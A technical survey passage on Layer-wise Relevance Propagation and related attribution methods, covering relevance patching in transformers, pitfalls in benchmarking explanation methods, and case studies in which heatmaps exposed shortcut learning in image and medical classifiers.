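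Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replaced the gradient with a coefficient from LRP. If a component has activation $a_n$ and relevance $R_n$, the coefficient $\rho_n$ satisfies $R_n = a_n \rho_n$, and the estimated effect is

$$(a_n^{\text{patch}} - a_n) \cdot \rho_n$$

The method, relevance patching, needs two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as attribution patching. The team tested both methods on sentences such as "After Tom and Ann went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Ann". They used 100 pairs of sentences and eight models. For four of the models, the table shows how each method's results correlate with those of activation patching, with attribution patching listed first. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output.

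| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

This is direct evidence of faithfulness because activation patching measures what happens when a component changes. The evidence covers only one narrow task, and the correlations were lowest for Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested.

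The experiments by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also do not help to decide between CP-LRP and AttnLRP. The researchers list the fixed-attention rule among the rules for transformers, but their experiments used neither it nor a special softmax rule. They changed the gradient for normalisation, activation functions and, in Qwen2 and Gemma2, products in the feed-forward layers. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* reports that early LRP software for transformers used the ordinary gradient for the activation functions in the feed-forward layers. The large gains for feed-forward outputs suggest that such omissions can matter a great deal.

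In a second experiment, the team searched Pythia-70M for the circuits that match a verb to a singular or plural subject. They measured how much of the model's performance remained when only a circuit was active. Relevance patching did about as well as Integrated Gradients, which needed ten steps for each estimate.

### Relevance as a tool for other tasks

An attribution can be useful for a task even if nobody has shown that it is faithful. Achtibat and colleagues used AttnLRP to find neurons in the language model Phi-1.5 that contributed to completing "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". One neuron in layer 17 responded to texts about cold. When they switched it off and strongly amplified another neuron linked to sweets, the model placed ice bears in a candy store. Changing the two neurons together can therefore redirect the output. But this is one chosen example, and strongly amplifying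 a neuron can change the output even if that neuron played little part in the original one.

*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a simplified form of AttnLRP to rank the variables that a trained forecasting model relies on. It averages the absolute relevance of each variable over many inputs, so the ranking does not use the signs of the scores or require an accurate explanation of any single forecast.

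Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, used AttnLRP to change a model's answers. Models that take both images and text sometimes describe objects not in the picture. Allouche and Keshet found that text tokens received most of the relevance, and that this imbalance tended to be greatest when the model was wrong. Their method, LIME, is unrelated to the older explanation method of the same name.

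Before the model produces each word, the method makes small changes to the keys and values in all the layers. It chooses the changes by minimising

$$L_{\text{relevance}} + \lambda L_{\text{KL}}$$

The first term falls as the image tokens gain relevance compared with the text tokens. The second penalises changes to the model's predicted probabilities for the next word, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. After each word, the method discards the changes. The model's weights stay the same, but every optimisation step has to differentiate through the relevance calculation, so the method needs much more computation than ordinary text generation.

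On POPE, a test with yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, the method raised the average accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 79.8% to 87.9%. The best of the five competing methods reached 87.0%. On questions about absent objects that often appear with those in the picture, a competitor did slightly better (86.3% against 85.5%).

These results show that the relevance scores are useful for steering the model. They are weaker evidence that the scores are faithful, because a cruder measure might also work if increasing it made the model rely more on the image. Competing methods that do not calculate relevance came within about one percentage point on average.

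In a captioning test, the share of LLaVA's captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 52% to 42.7%. The share of present objects that the captions mentioned also fell, from 75.2% to 72%, so some of the improvement may come from more cautious descriptions. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 25.6% to 21.2%, but the share of present objects mentioned rose from 55.1% to 56.5%.

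## How software settings and metrics change the ranking

In the tests on an image transformer, switching from the epsilon rule to the gamma rule mattered far more than switching from CP-LRP to AttnLRP. A published score for "LRP" may depend more on the settings than on the method. Sarpong and Commey argue that a comparison should use the same reference, path and way of removing features for every method. Several less visible software settings must also match.

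### Settings that have to match

One program may explain the logit and another the probability after the softmax. Suppose the small two-input network has two classes, with scores $h_1 - h_2 = 2$ and $h_1 - 0.5h_2 = 2.5$. Gradient times Input gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ the values −1 and 3 for the first class's logit, so $x_2$ matters more, but −0.24 and 0.12 for that class's probability, so $x_1$ matters more. Both results are correct, but they would count as a disagreement in a comparison.

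Localisation scores also depend on which class is explained. iNNvestigate explains the highest-scoring class by default, while Kohlbrenner and colleagues always explained the labelled one. If an image labelled "dog" also contains a cat and the network predicts "cat", a good heatmap for "cat" falls outside the dog's bounding box and gets a poor localisation score.

Switching Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline to an average baseline can flip the sign of most features' scores, according to research that Sarpong and Commey cite. The colour that zero represents in an image depends on the preprocessing. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) used a baseline of 0 for all their image datasets in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. They normalised a set of aerial photographs, so zero is the average colour in that set, but they list no normalisation for retinal scans, where zero would be black.

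Sarpong and Commey limit the match between the epsilon rule and Gradient times Input to networks without biases. With a negligible $\varepsilon$, the match also holds in networks with biases if the software keeps the biases in the rule's denominator. If the software leaves them out, the two methods can give scores of opposite sign.

The last step turns three colour channels into one score per pixel. Suppose pixel A has relevances of 3, −2 and 0 in its channels and pixel B has 1, 1 and 0. Adding the channels gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 2. Adding their absolute values gives A 5 and B 2, which reverses the order. Klein and colleagues kept only positive scores for every method, so a pixel that counts against the class looks the same as an irrelevant one.

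The scale of the relevance scores affects measures of stability. If one program starts LRP with an output relevance of 1 and another starts with a logit of 10, the first program's scores are a tenth as large, and so are their changes when the image changes slightly. Its heatmaps therefore appear ten times as stable unless the experimenter normalises both sets first.

### What "LRP" means by default

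The epsilon rule is Captum's default LRP rule and the only one in DeepExplain. On a ReLU network, it gives nearly the same result as Gradient times Input when $\varepsilon$ is small. A benchmark that lists "LRP" and "Gradient times Input" separately may therefore include one method twice and leave out the composites that LRP's developers recommend for deep image classifiers.

Klein and colleagues chose their rules, but their main ranking combines two different methods under the name "LRP". On convolutional networks, they used epsilon in linear layers and gamma in convolutional, pooling and batch normalisation layers. On transformers, they used z-plus everywhere because they considered it the only rule that worked there, although AttnLRP appeared the same year. In the convolutional networks, they also replaced activation functions that can output negative values. Unlike canonisation, this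 changes what a network computes.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, found that LRP could outperform every other method they tested, but only with carefully chosen rules and parameters. The result also depended on the network's architecture and how it was implemented.

Rao and colleagues also identified a mismatch in the layers at which methods work. Grad-CAM usually explains only the part of the network above the last convolutional layer, which is easier than tracing a score back to the pixels. When they ran all methods at the input, a middle layer and the final convolutional layer, some of the apparent differences between methods practically vanished.

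One of their tests arranges four photographs in a grid and gives each its own classification head, which has no connection to the other three photographs. When a method explains one head's score, any relevance it assigns to the other photographs is therefore wrong. Two of the four photographs show the same class, which reveals methods that highlight everything resembling that class. Grad-CAM, for example, highlighted a second butterfly that could not have influenced the score.

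### What canonisation changes

Merging batch normalisation into the neighbouring layer can change which inputs receive relevance. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −2 to a sum, and batch normalisation multiplies the sum by −1 and adds 2. If the software passes relevance through the normalisation unchanged, the z-plus rule gives it all to the first input. After merging, the contributions are −3 and 2, so only the second input receives relevance.

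In *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of canonisation on four image classifiers, using photographs from 50 ImageNet classes. They ran Zennit with two composites. Both used the epsilon rule in fully connected layers, but in convolutional layers one used alpha 1 beta 0 and the other used alpha 2 beta 1. The table shows scores before and after canonisation, and higher is better.

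| Network | Rule in convolutional layers | Region-removal score | Share of relevance in the object's box |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | alpha 1 | 0.36 → 0.39 | 0.64 → 0.71 |
| VGG-16 | alpha 2 | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.65 → 0.77 |
| ResNet-18 | alpha 1 | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.65 → 0.69 |
| ResNet-18 | alpha 2 | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.69 → 0.75 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | alpha 1 | 0.28 → 0.30 | 0.69 → 0.79 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | alpha 2 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.79 → 0.73 |
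| DenseNet-121 | alpha 1 | 0.26 → 0.33 | 0.71 → 0.77 |
| DenseNet-121 | alpha 2 | 0.25 → 0.33 | 0.68 → 0.81 |

Canonisation usually helped, but it also changed which composite ranked first. On EfficientNet-B0, alpha 2 placed more relevance in the box before canonisation, and alpha 1 did so afterwards. On DenseNet-121, alpha 1 led before canonisation and alpha 2 afterwards. The EfficientNet-B0 reversal also occurred on Pascal VOC, where alpha 2 fell from 0.37 to 0.34 and alpha 1 rose from 0.30 to 0.39. A study that skips canonisation could therefore recommend the wrong composite for these networks.

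Canonisation often made heatmaps for different classes more alike. For alpha 1 on DenseNet-121, the similarity rose from 0.39 to 0.48. Pahde and colleagues think this happens because the maps focus more on the object. That is plausible for photographs of one object, but one could defend a rule that ignores the class in the same way.

They also compared the heatmaps for two different answers to the same question, a comparison missing from the original CLEVR-XAI benchmark. For z-plus with the box rule at the input, the combination that had been best at locating the right object on that benchmark, the two heatmaps were almost the same, with a similarity between 0.98 and 1.00.

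### A search over 2,592 settings

Pahde and colleagues then searched for the best $\gamma$ values on VGG-13. They divided its layers into four groups (lower, middle and upper convolutional layers, and fully connected layers) and tried six values from 0 to 10 in each. Testing every combination with and without canonisation gave $2 \cdot 6^4 = 2592$ settings.

Large values of $\gamma$ in the lower layers improved faithfulness, localisation and complexity because they reduced noise. The values in these layers also largely determined how stable the heatmaps were. Sensitivity to the class depended mostly on $\gamma$ in the fully connected layers, which agrees with the results of Sixt and colleagues. Canonisation changed which lower-layer value gave the best faithfulness.

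No setting was best on every measure, and the best settings for different measures gave visibly different heatmaps of the same photograph. The published curves show the effect of changing the settings for one group of layers, averaged over all settings of the others, so they could hide combinations that work unusually well or badly.

### Whether tuning LRP alone is unfair

A comparison that leaves LRP at its default setting is unfair if LRP's developers advise against that variant. Choosing rules for a network is part of using LRP, while the plain gradient has nothing to tune.

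However, a search favours the method that gets more attempts. If 1,296 settings were equally good and differed only by independent measurement errors, the best would still appear more than three standard deviations above the average. *Playing the Network Backward* removed this bias by choosing settings on one set of images and measuring on another, but the comparison is still unfair if the competing methods keep poor settings.

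Methods compared with LRP can have poor settings too. Klein and colleagues fitted LIME's linear model to only 10 altered copies of each image, although their grid divides a 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 segments. Alber's example used 1,000 copies. LIME ranked near the bottom on images, and Klein's team advises against using it for them, but this result may apply only to LIME with very few samples. The small sample cannot fully explain the low ranking, since LIME had the best average faithfulness rank on point clouds with the same number of samples.

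The settings for all the methods were chosen by looking at heatmaps for five examples per dataset. A later check found that the rankings changed little under reasonable settings, but it covered only the top five methods. LRP was probably not among them, since its average faithfulness rank on images was about 12.5 out of 17.

A fair comparison gives every adjustable method the same number of tuning trials and reports both its default and tuned results. If methods are tuned on the measure used to rank them, the ranking shows only how well each can do on that measure.

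### Bugs and rounding errors

A coding error can look like a property of a method. Sixt and colleagues confirmed the Guided Backprop bug in the 2018 randomisation study. The bug made Guided Backprop's failure look more complete than it was, and also affected Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backprop with Grad-CAM.

Sixt and colleagues altered DeepLIFT so that relevance for different starting points should converge, but they measured a similarity of 0 in the first layers of ResNet-50, which they attribute to numerical instability. Because low similarity counts as a good result in this test, numerical errors can improve a method's score.

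Klein and colleagues found that storing heatmap values in 32 bits instead of 64 rounded some heatmaps entirely to zero and made some metric scores infinite or undefined.

Printed formulas can also introduce errors. DenseNet has a ReLU between each batch normalisation and the next convolution, so Pahde and colleagues first swap the normalisation and the ReLU. The new ReLU needs a threshold *z*, the input at which the normalisation gives zero. When the scaling factor is negative, inputs below *z* should pass, but the printed formula passes those below −*z*. Code that uses the printed formula would change the network's predictions. Comparing the logits before and after canonisation would reveal the mistake.

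### Quantus and OpenXAI

Quantus, a Python library that Hedström and colleagues introduced in 2022, runs many metrics on the same heatmaps through one interface, much as iNNvestigate provides one interface for many explanation methods. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025) lists Quantus's six families of metrics. Each family has a blind spot, which the table's last column illustrates with an uninformative heatmap.

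| Family | Typical measure | Uninformative heatmap that can score well |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | change in the output as pixels disappear or return | the centre of the picture, when pixels return |
| Robustness | largest change in the heatmap after a small change to the input | the same heatmap for every image |
| Localisation | share of relevance inside the object | an outline drawn without using the network |
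| Complexity | how few pixels hold most of the relevance | one arbitrary pixel |
| Randomisation | similarity of heatmaps for two classes | random noise |
| Axiomatic | whether the scores add up to the output | the output spread evenly over all pixels |

OpenXAI, which Agarwal, Saxena and colleagues presented in 2022, focuses on tabular data such as credit records. It measures the faithfulness and stability of explanations and whether they are equally good for different groups of people, and it publishes leaderboards. A leaderboard fixes the data and metrics but ranks only the variant of each method that someone submitted.

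A shared metric can still favour the wrong method if it receives the wrong kind of score. Infidelity, a common faithfulness metric, compares a predicted change with the actual one:

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top \phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Here *I* is the amount subtracted from the input and $\phi$ is the attribution. The product $I^\top \phi$ makes sense if $\phi$ is a sensitivity. LRP scores are contributions, so they first need to be divided by the input values.

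In the small network, setting $x_1$ to zero leaves the output unchanged, and setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it by 3. When the relevance scores are divided by the inputs, LRP-0 predicts drops of −1 and 3, and z-plus predicts 0.67 and 1.33. The average squared errors are 0.5 for LRP-0 and 1.61 for z-plus, so LRP-0 ranks higher. Without the division, the predictions for $x_2$ double, and the ranking reverses because the errors become 5 for LRP-0 and 0.28 for z-plus.

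### When the metrics disagree

LATEC, a benchmark by Klein and colleagues, tests how much a ranking depends on the metric. It applies 17 attribution and attention methods and 20 metrics to images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds, with 50 inputs per combination. The table shows some of the ranks for images on five faithfulness metrics, from 1 (best) to 17 (worst).

| Method | Pixel flipping | Deletion | Insertion | ROAD | Sufficiency |
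|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 14 | 11 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| Guided Backprop | 2 | 8 | 10 | 17 | 7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 10 | 14 | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| Gradient times Input | 7 | 5 | 8 | 15 | 4 |

Guided Backprop came second on pixel flipping and last on ROAD, although both tests remove the highest-rated pixels. Pixel flipping replaced those pixels with black and recorded the class score, while ROAD replaced them with noisy estimates from neighbouring pixels and recorded accuracy. An experimenter who used only one of these tests could judge the method good or bad depending on which test they chose.

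LRP's ranks are more consistent than they look. It ranked between 11th and 16th on ten of the eleven faithfulness metrics and first on sufficiency, which measures whether inputs with similar heatmaps receive the same predicted class. Sufficiency tests a different property because it does not alter the input. The other ten results are evidence against the LRP variants in this benchmark, but not against a composite on a canonised network or AttnLRP on a transformer.

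Klein and colleagues also compared the spread of each method's ranks with the spread of random ranks. The metrics agreed significantly better than chance in only about 27% of cases for occlusion, Gradient times Input, DeepLIFT and Score-CAM (a gradient-free relative of Grad-CAM), so an average rank means little for these methods.

The complexity metrics do agree with each other. LRP came first on all three for images, but these metrics treat every pixel separately, so 100 scattered pixels count as no more complex than 100 pixels in one patch. Klein and colleagues doubt that this matches what people find easy to understand. They recommend starting with Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over several baselines. It generally did well on faithfulness and robustness but came last on complexity for images.

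The metrics also have settings. If a metric's scores barely differed between methods, the team adjusted its settings before ranking the methods. This makes a metric more informative, but can also exaggerate differences that hardly matter.

### Tests of the metrics themselves

Sarpong and Commey cite earlier work that also found weak agreement, with the method ranked highest by one faithfulness metric often ranked lowest by another. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) examines whether some metrics duplicate others. If they do, several favourable results might amount to only one piece of evidence.

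*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) introduces MetaQuantus, which tests metrics without needing a correct explanation. It makes small changes that should barely affect a metric's scores and disruptive changes that should clearly affect them. A metric that fails either test is unreliable, but one that passes both could still consistently measure the wrong property.

*Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) scores a heatmap relative to its inverse, which ranks the least relevant features first. This gives an otherwise arbitrary number a point of comparison, and it is available for many metrics through Quantus. *Ranking XAI Methods for Head and Neck Cancer Outcome Prediction* (2026) applies LATEC's ranking scheme to medical scans and favors methods that rank high on both faithfulness and plausibility. Plausibility has the same weakness as object boxes because it rewards heatmaps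 that look right to people.

Ranks make metrics with different scales comparable, but they don't show how large the differences between methods are. They also depend on which methods are compared, since adding a near-copy of one method moves every method ranked below it down a place.

### A protocol for comparing methods

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist. It covers the question (model and output, features and display, baseline), the method (how features are removed, path or sampling, mathematical guarantees, approximation error) and the evidence (a randomisation test, measures of faithfulness and stability, known weaknesses). No item asks for LRP's rule in each layer or for canonisation, so a comparison that includes LRP needs more detail. The following protocol combines the checklist with the problems above:

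1. Choose one network, one class per image and one output, normally the logit. Check that every program returns the same logit for the same image, including after canonisation.
2. Explain the same features at the same layer with every method. If Grad-CAM is included, run the other methods at its layer too.
3. Describe baselines and input limits as they look in the picture, such as "black" or "average colour", as well as in numbers.
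4. List LRP's rule and parameters for every layer, the treatment of biases and pooling, the canonisers, the starting relevance and the library version. For VGG-16, an entry might read: "epsilon $10^{-6}$ in fully connected layers, gamma 0.25 in convolutional layers, box rule at the input, biases in the denominator, winner-take-all pooling, start at the logit, Zennit 1.0.0."
5. Test the code on a small ReLU network, where LRP-0 should match Gradient times Input. On the full network, add up the raw relevance at each layer to find unexpected gains or losses.
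6. Give each adjustable method the same number of trials on images kept apart from the final test. Report both default and tuned results.
7. Save the raw, signed scores in 64-bit precision, then combine colours and normalise in the same way for all methods.
8. Fix the metrics and their settings before looking at the ranking. Include at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability, and compare heatmaps for two classes of the same image.
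9. Put a random map, a centre map and an edge detector through the same tests.
10. Publish the score on each metric beside any average rank. If two methods disagree, first repeat the sampled ones with more samples or steps, and report a real disagreement only if it remains.

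## What users found with relevance maps in practice

Many people who use LRP want to know whether their own network relies on something it shouldn't, and they don't need a ranking of methods for that. A heatmap can suggest what the network might be relying on, and they can then change the data and see how the network responds.

### The horse classifier and the source tag

The best-known case comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching people's reactions. A "Clever Hans" classifier likewise gives right answers for the wrong reason.

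The team compared a deep network pretrained on ImageNet with a Fisher vector classifier, using photographs from Pascal VOC 2007. The Fisher vector classifier describes small patches of a picture by their edges, summarises these descriptions over eight areas of the picture and feeds the result to a linear model. On horses, average precision was almost the same for the deep network (81.6%) and the Fisher vector classifier (80.5%), so nothing in the test results suggested a problem.

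The deep network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector heatmap highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a copyright notice giving the image's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a notice, and nobody had spotted the pattern in almost a decade of using the dataset.

To check the finding, the team edited the tag out of a horse picture. The Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When the team pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier classified the picture as a horse. Over the whole test set, this classifier also detected a much larger share of the horses when the tag was present than when it was absent.

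For the Fisher vector classifier, the team used LRP-0 in the linear model, the epsilon rule in the next step and the flat rule down to the pixels. For the deep network, they used alpha 2 beta 1 throughout. Other rules would probably have revealed the tag too, since it made a strong positive contribution in a fixed place. Occlusion would also have worked, because cutting out the tag is an occlusion test. The case is therefore stronger evidence for inspecting heatmaps than for using any particular propagation rule.

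The method mattered more for a network that played Breakout, a video game in which a ball is bounced off a paddle to break down a wall. Lapuschkin and colleagues used the alpha 1 beta 0 rule, with the w-squared rule at the input because the black background has the value zero. After about 40 rounds of training, relevance began to build up on the tunnels the network dug at the sides of the wall. Gradient maps did not respond to the tunnels. Anyone watching the game could confirm the tunneling strategy, which earlier researchers had also seen.

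### Grouping thousands of heatmaps

Inspecting heatmaps one at a time takes too long for a large dataset. Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heatmaps into groups so that a person only has to look at a few examples of each:

1. Calculate a heatmap for every image of one class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, such as 20 by 20.
3. Link each heatmap to the ones most similar to it. The matrix *W* contains 1 for each linked pair and 0 otherwise.
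4. Calculate the eigenvalues of $L = D - W$, where the diagonal matrix *D* contains each heatmap's number of links.
5. Sort the eigenvalues, look for a sudden jump, and inspect the groups that it indicates.

Each completely separate group produces one eigenvalue of zero. Suppose there are four heatmaps, with A linked to B and C linked to D. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros indicate two groups. Real groups are rarely so separate. If a weak link of 0.1 joins B to C, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105, and the jump from 0.095 to 2 still indicates two groups. The study used a normalised version of *L*, which allows comparisons between classes with different numbers of images.

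SpRAy found that the Fisher vector classifier used four strategies on horse pictures: it relied on the horse and rider, the hurdles at show-jumping events, the tag in upright pictures, or the tag in wide pictures. The deep network's heatmaps formed one connected group. Clustering the photographs themselves did not reveal the tag, because it grouped pictures by scene and colour.

SpRAy also exposed a fault in the deep network that the team had missed when they reviewed heatmaps for all 20 classes. The network needed square images, so the software had padded the others by repeating their border pixels. In many aeroplane pictures this produced plain blue bands at the top and bottom, and one small group of heatmaps highlighted these bands.

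The team tested this by filling the gaps in other ways. Random noise lowered the aeroplane score the most, and sky blue lowered it much less. In pictures without aeroplanes, plain bands of a suitable colour raised the score. The bands had only a minor influence, though, since most of the relevance in aeroplane pictures still fell on the aeroplane.

The weak class sensitivity of alpha 2 beta 1 was only a minor problem here, because the heatmaps were used just to find a candidate location. Changes in the aeroplane score then showed that the bands mattered for that class.

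Anders and colleagues later repeated the horse analysis to demonstrate ViRelAy, a viewer they released with Zennit. They found several small outlying groups, each with a different copyright notice.

### The search through ImageNet

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, too many to compare their eigenvalues by hand, so Anders, Weber and colleagues ranked the classes automatically in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019). A class scores high when its groups of heatmaps lie far apart relative to the spread within each group. They explained VGG-16 with a composite that uses the epsilon rule near the output, the gamma rule in the middle and the box rule near the input.

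The search produced several suspects:

- For "garbage truck", one group of heatmaps highlighted a watermark.
- For "carton", the heatmaps highlighted two watermarks, one in Chinese characters and one in Latin letters.
- For "stole", they highlighted the heads of shop mannequins.
- For "mountain bike", the suspicious group had a grey border and a watermark.
- For "swimming trunks", one group consisted of pictures of men's upper bodies.

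A person still has to inspect the groups, as the swimming trunks example shows. The two groups that stood out most contained ordinary pictures of trunks, and the suspicious group ranked third out of 32. It emerged from relevance at an intermediate layer, where the class's groups were furthest apart, rather than from the pixel heatmaps.

To test the ranking, the team inspected the 20 highest-scoring classes, the 20 lowest and 63 random ones. High scores were a good sign of a suspicious feature, but some low-scoring classes had one too. The team judged by eye which features were suspicious. Visual inspection is a weaker test than the one with the horse tag, because a watermark can be common in a class without affecting the network's prediction.

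A test with handwritten digits did measure the effect on the network. The team trained ten networks, one for each digit, with 20% of that digit's training examples coloured, and then coloured every digit in the test set. Accuracy fell from at least 98% to below 30% for the networks for 0, 3, 6, 7 and 9, and SpRAy flagged all five. It missed the network for 8, which also often misclassified coloured digits as 8. It also flagged the network for 1, although the colour caused comparatively few errors there.

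The fault is hard to find from a network's activations alone. In another experiment, the team put a small grey patch on a quarter of the aeroplane pictures in CIFAR-10 and searched the activations for outliers, but the search did barely better than chance. They did not run SpRAy on the same pictures, so the experiment doesn't show whether heatmaps would have done better.

*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) used explanation techniques built on LRP and found similar faults to be widespread in models trained without labels. Other systems often build on such models and could inherit their faults.

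### Faults planted in tissue images

In *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues (2020) studied networks that detect cancer in stained tissue. They trained GoogLeNet separately on skin, breast and lung tumours. The F1 scores (maximum 1), which combine missed cases and false alarms, were 0.87, 0.95 and 0.90. For the heatmaps, they used the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 1$ in the fully connected layer and alpha 1 beta 0 in the convolutional layers.

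A pathologist labelled about 8,500 cells, and the team tested whether cancer cells received more positive relevance than other tissue. They measured this with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. All three networks did clearly better than chance. The skin network did worse on two of its five test images, in which immune cells inside the tumour also received some positive relevance. Without those two images, its AUC rose to 0.94. The network may have learned to treat immune cells as weak evidence of cancer, since the two often occur together.

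The team then examined three kinds of bias:

- **Labels based on the centre.** In an existing set of 2,116 breast tissue images, the label depended only on the cell in the middle. The heatmaps concentrated there. Training on randomly placed crops spread the relevance more evenly and improved the AUC by 5%.
- **A mark on one class.** The team placed a square of 5 by 5 pixels in the corner of every cancer image. The network reached 100% accuracy on test images with the same mark, and its heatmaps highlighted the square.
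- **A missing tissue type.** The team left dead tissue out of the training data for skin cancer. The network then mistook large areas of it for cancer, and half of the dead regions they measured had positive relevance on average. A network trained on the full data made the distinction correctly.

Hägele and colleagues planted the square and removed the dead tissue themselves, and they strengthened the centre bias by not shifting the images during training. Their experiments show that heatmaps can reveal a known fault, sometimes from a single image, but they don't show how often a pathologist would find a fault that wasn't already known.

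They add that any sufficiently detailed heatmap should work, not only LRP's. Detail matters because the planted square covers 0.06% of a 200 by 200 image. Grad-CAM's maps have only the resolution of the last feature map, so they could easily blur such a small mark into its surroundings.

### Alzheimer's disease in brain scans

Sixt and colleagues suggest that the class insensitivity of rules such as z-plus may do no harm when low-level features are enough for the task, and give Alzheimer's MRI as an example. If the early layers already detect the visible signs of the disease, a heatmap is nearly as informative without showing how the later layers combine them.

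The early results fit this suggestion but don't prove it. Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, compared LRP at beta values of 0, 0.5 and 1 with Guided Backprop. All highlighted fairly similar areas in patients. LRP assigned much more relevance to patients than to healthy people, but Guided Backprop did not. Healthy people whom the network mistook for patients had less relevance than real patients, but in similar places. The amount of relevance therefore varied more than its location, but the amount alone is weak evidence for the heatmap because, under conservation, it mostly repeats the network's output.

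In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) followed up their heatmaps with a separate experiment. They used 990 scans of patients and 990 of healthy people of similar age and sex. Researchers often use software to remove the skull from such scans, which leaves a sharp edge around the brain. In the heatmaps, made with the alpha 1 beta 0 rule throughout, most of the relevance was near this edge.

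To test whether the texture inside the brain mattered, the team converted the scans to pure black and white at three brightness thresholds and trained new networks on them. Without the skull, average accuracy was 78.1%, 79.6% and 81.6%, compared with 81.6% for the original grey images, so networks given only shape did nearly as well. With the skull left in, accuracy was only 71.1% on the grey images but 78.0% on black and white images at the highest threshold. Sharp outlines seem to help these networks even when the skull is left in.

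Like ROAR, this check relies on retraining, so it shows that a network can learn the task without texture, but not that the original network didn't use it. The heatmaps of the black and white networks correlated only moderately with the original ones (0.51 to 0.58).

Tinauer and colleagues call the result a Clever Hans effect. That is debatable, because Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so the brain's outline, unlike a copyright tag, can carry medical information.

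The study used only the z-plus rule. Once the skull is removed from the images, the background is zero, so z-plus can place relevance only on the brain's side of the edge. The flat or box rule could have spread some relevance outside the brain. Either rule would probably still have drawn attention to the outline, but the finding is persuasive because of the retraining.

Differences in brain size also make relevance harder to compare between patients. Hofmann, Goltermann and colleagues (2025), in *The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis*, ran an LRP composite from iNNvestigate on networks that estimate a person's age from a brain scan. Because LRP conserves relevance, the same estimate is spread over more points in a larger brain. An estimate of 60 years gives an average relevance of 0.06 per point in a brain with 1,000 points and 0.05 in one with 1,200. The team therefore corrected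 for size before comparing people, because a difference in brain size could otherwise look like a difference in what the network used.

### How often heatmaps mislead

The horse tag and the blue bands show that a heatmap can lead users to a real fault that accuracy figures miss, but not how often heatmaps mislead users. A team that follows up a suspicious heatmap is more likely to publish if it confirms a fault. Developers of LRP also co-wrote the horse, ImageNet and tissue studies, so these are not independent trials of the method.

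Measuring the error rate requires tasks where the correct location is known. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) used networks that predict a property of one brain structure, such as the volume of the hippocampus, and measured how often heatmaps highlighted areas outside the correct region. The table shows the false positive rates of four composites and SmoothGrad. Each composite uses the epsilon rule in fully connected layers and the rule named in the table in convolutional layers.

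| Property predicted | Alpha 2 beta 1 | Alpha 2 beta 1, flat at input | z-plus | z-plus, flat at input | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of the pallidum | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Brightness of the putamen | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Volume of the caudate | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| Volume of the hippocampus | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.00 |

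The flat rule lowered the false-positive rate in every case, but even the best composite produced far more false positives than SmoothGrad. Someone who looked only at the z-plus composite's heatmap for hippocampal volume could easily have concluded that the network relied on unrelated parts of the brain.

A blank heatmap would have a false positive rate of zero, so a low rate alone does not make a heatmap good. SmoothGrad also did very badly on the synthetic sea temperatures, where the test compared the size and sign of each contribution. The brain test measures only where the relevance falls, which is also what a user looking for a source tag or a watermark needs to know.
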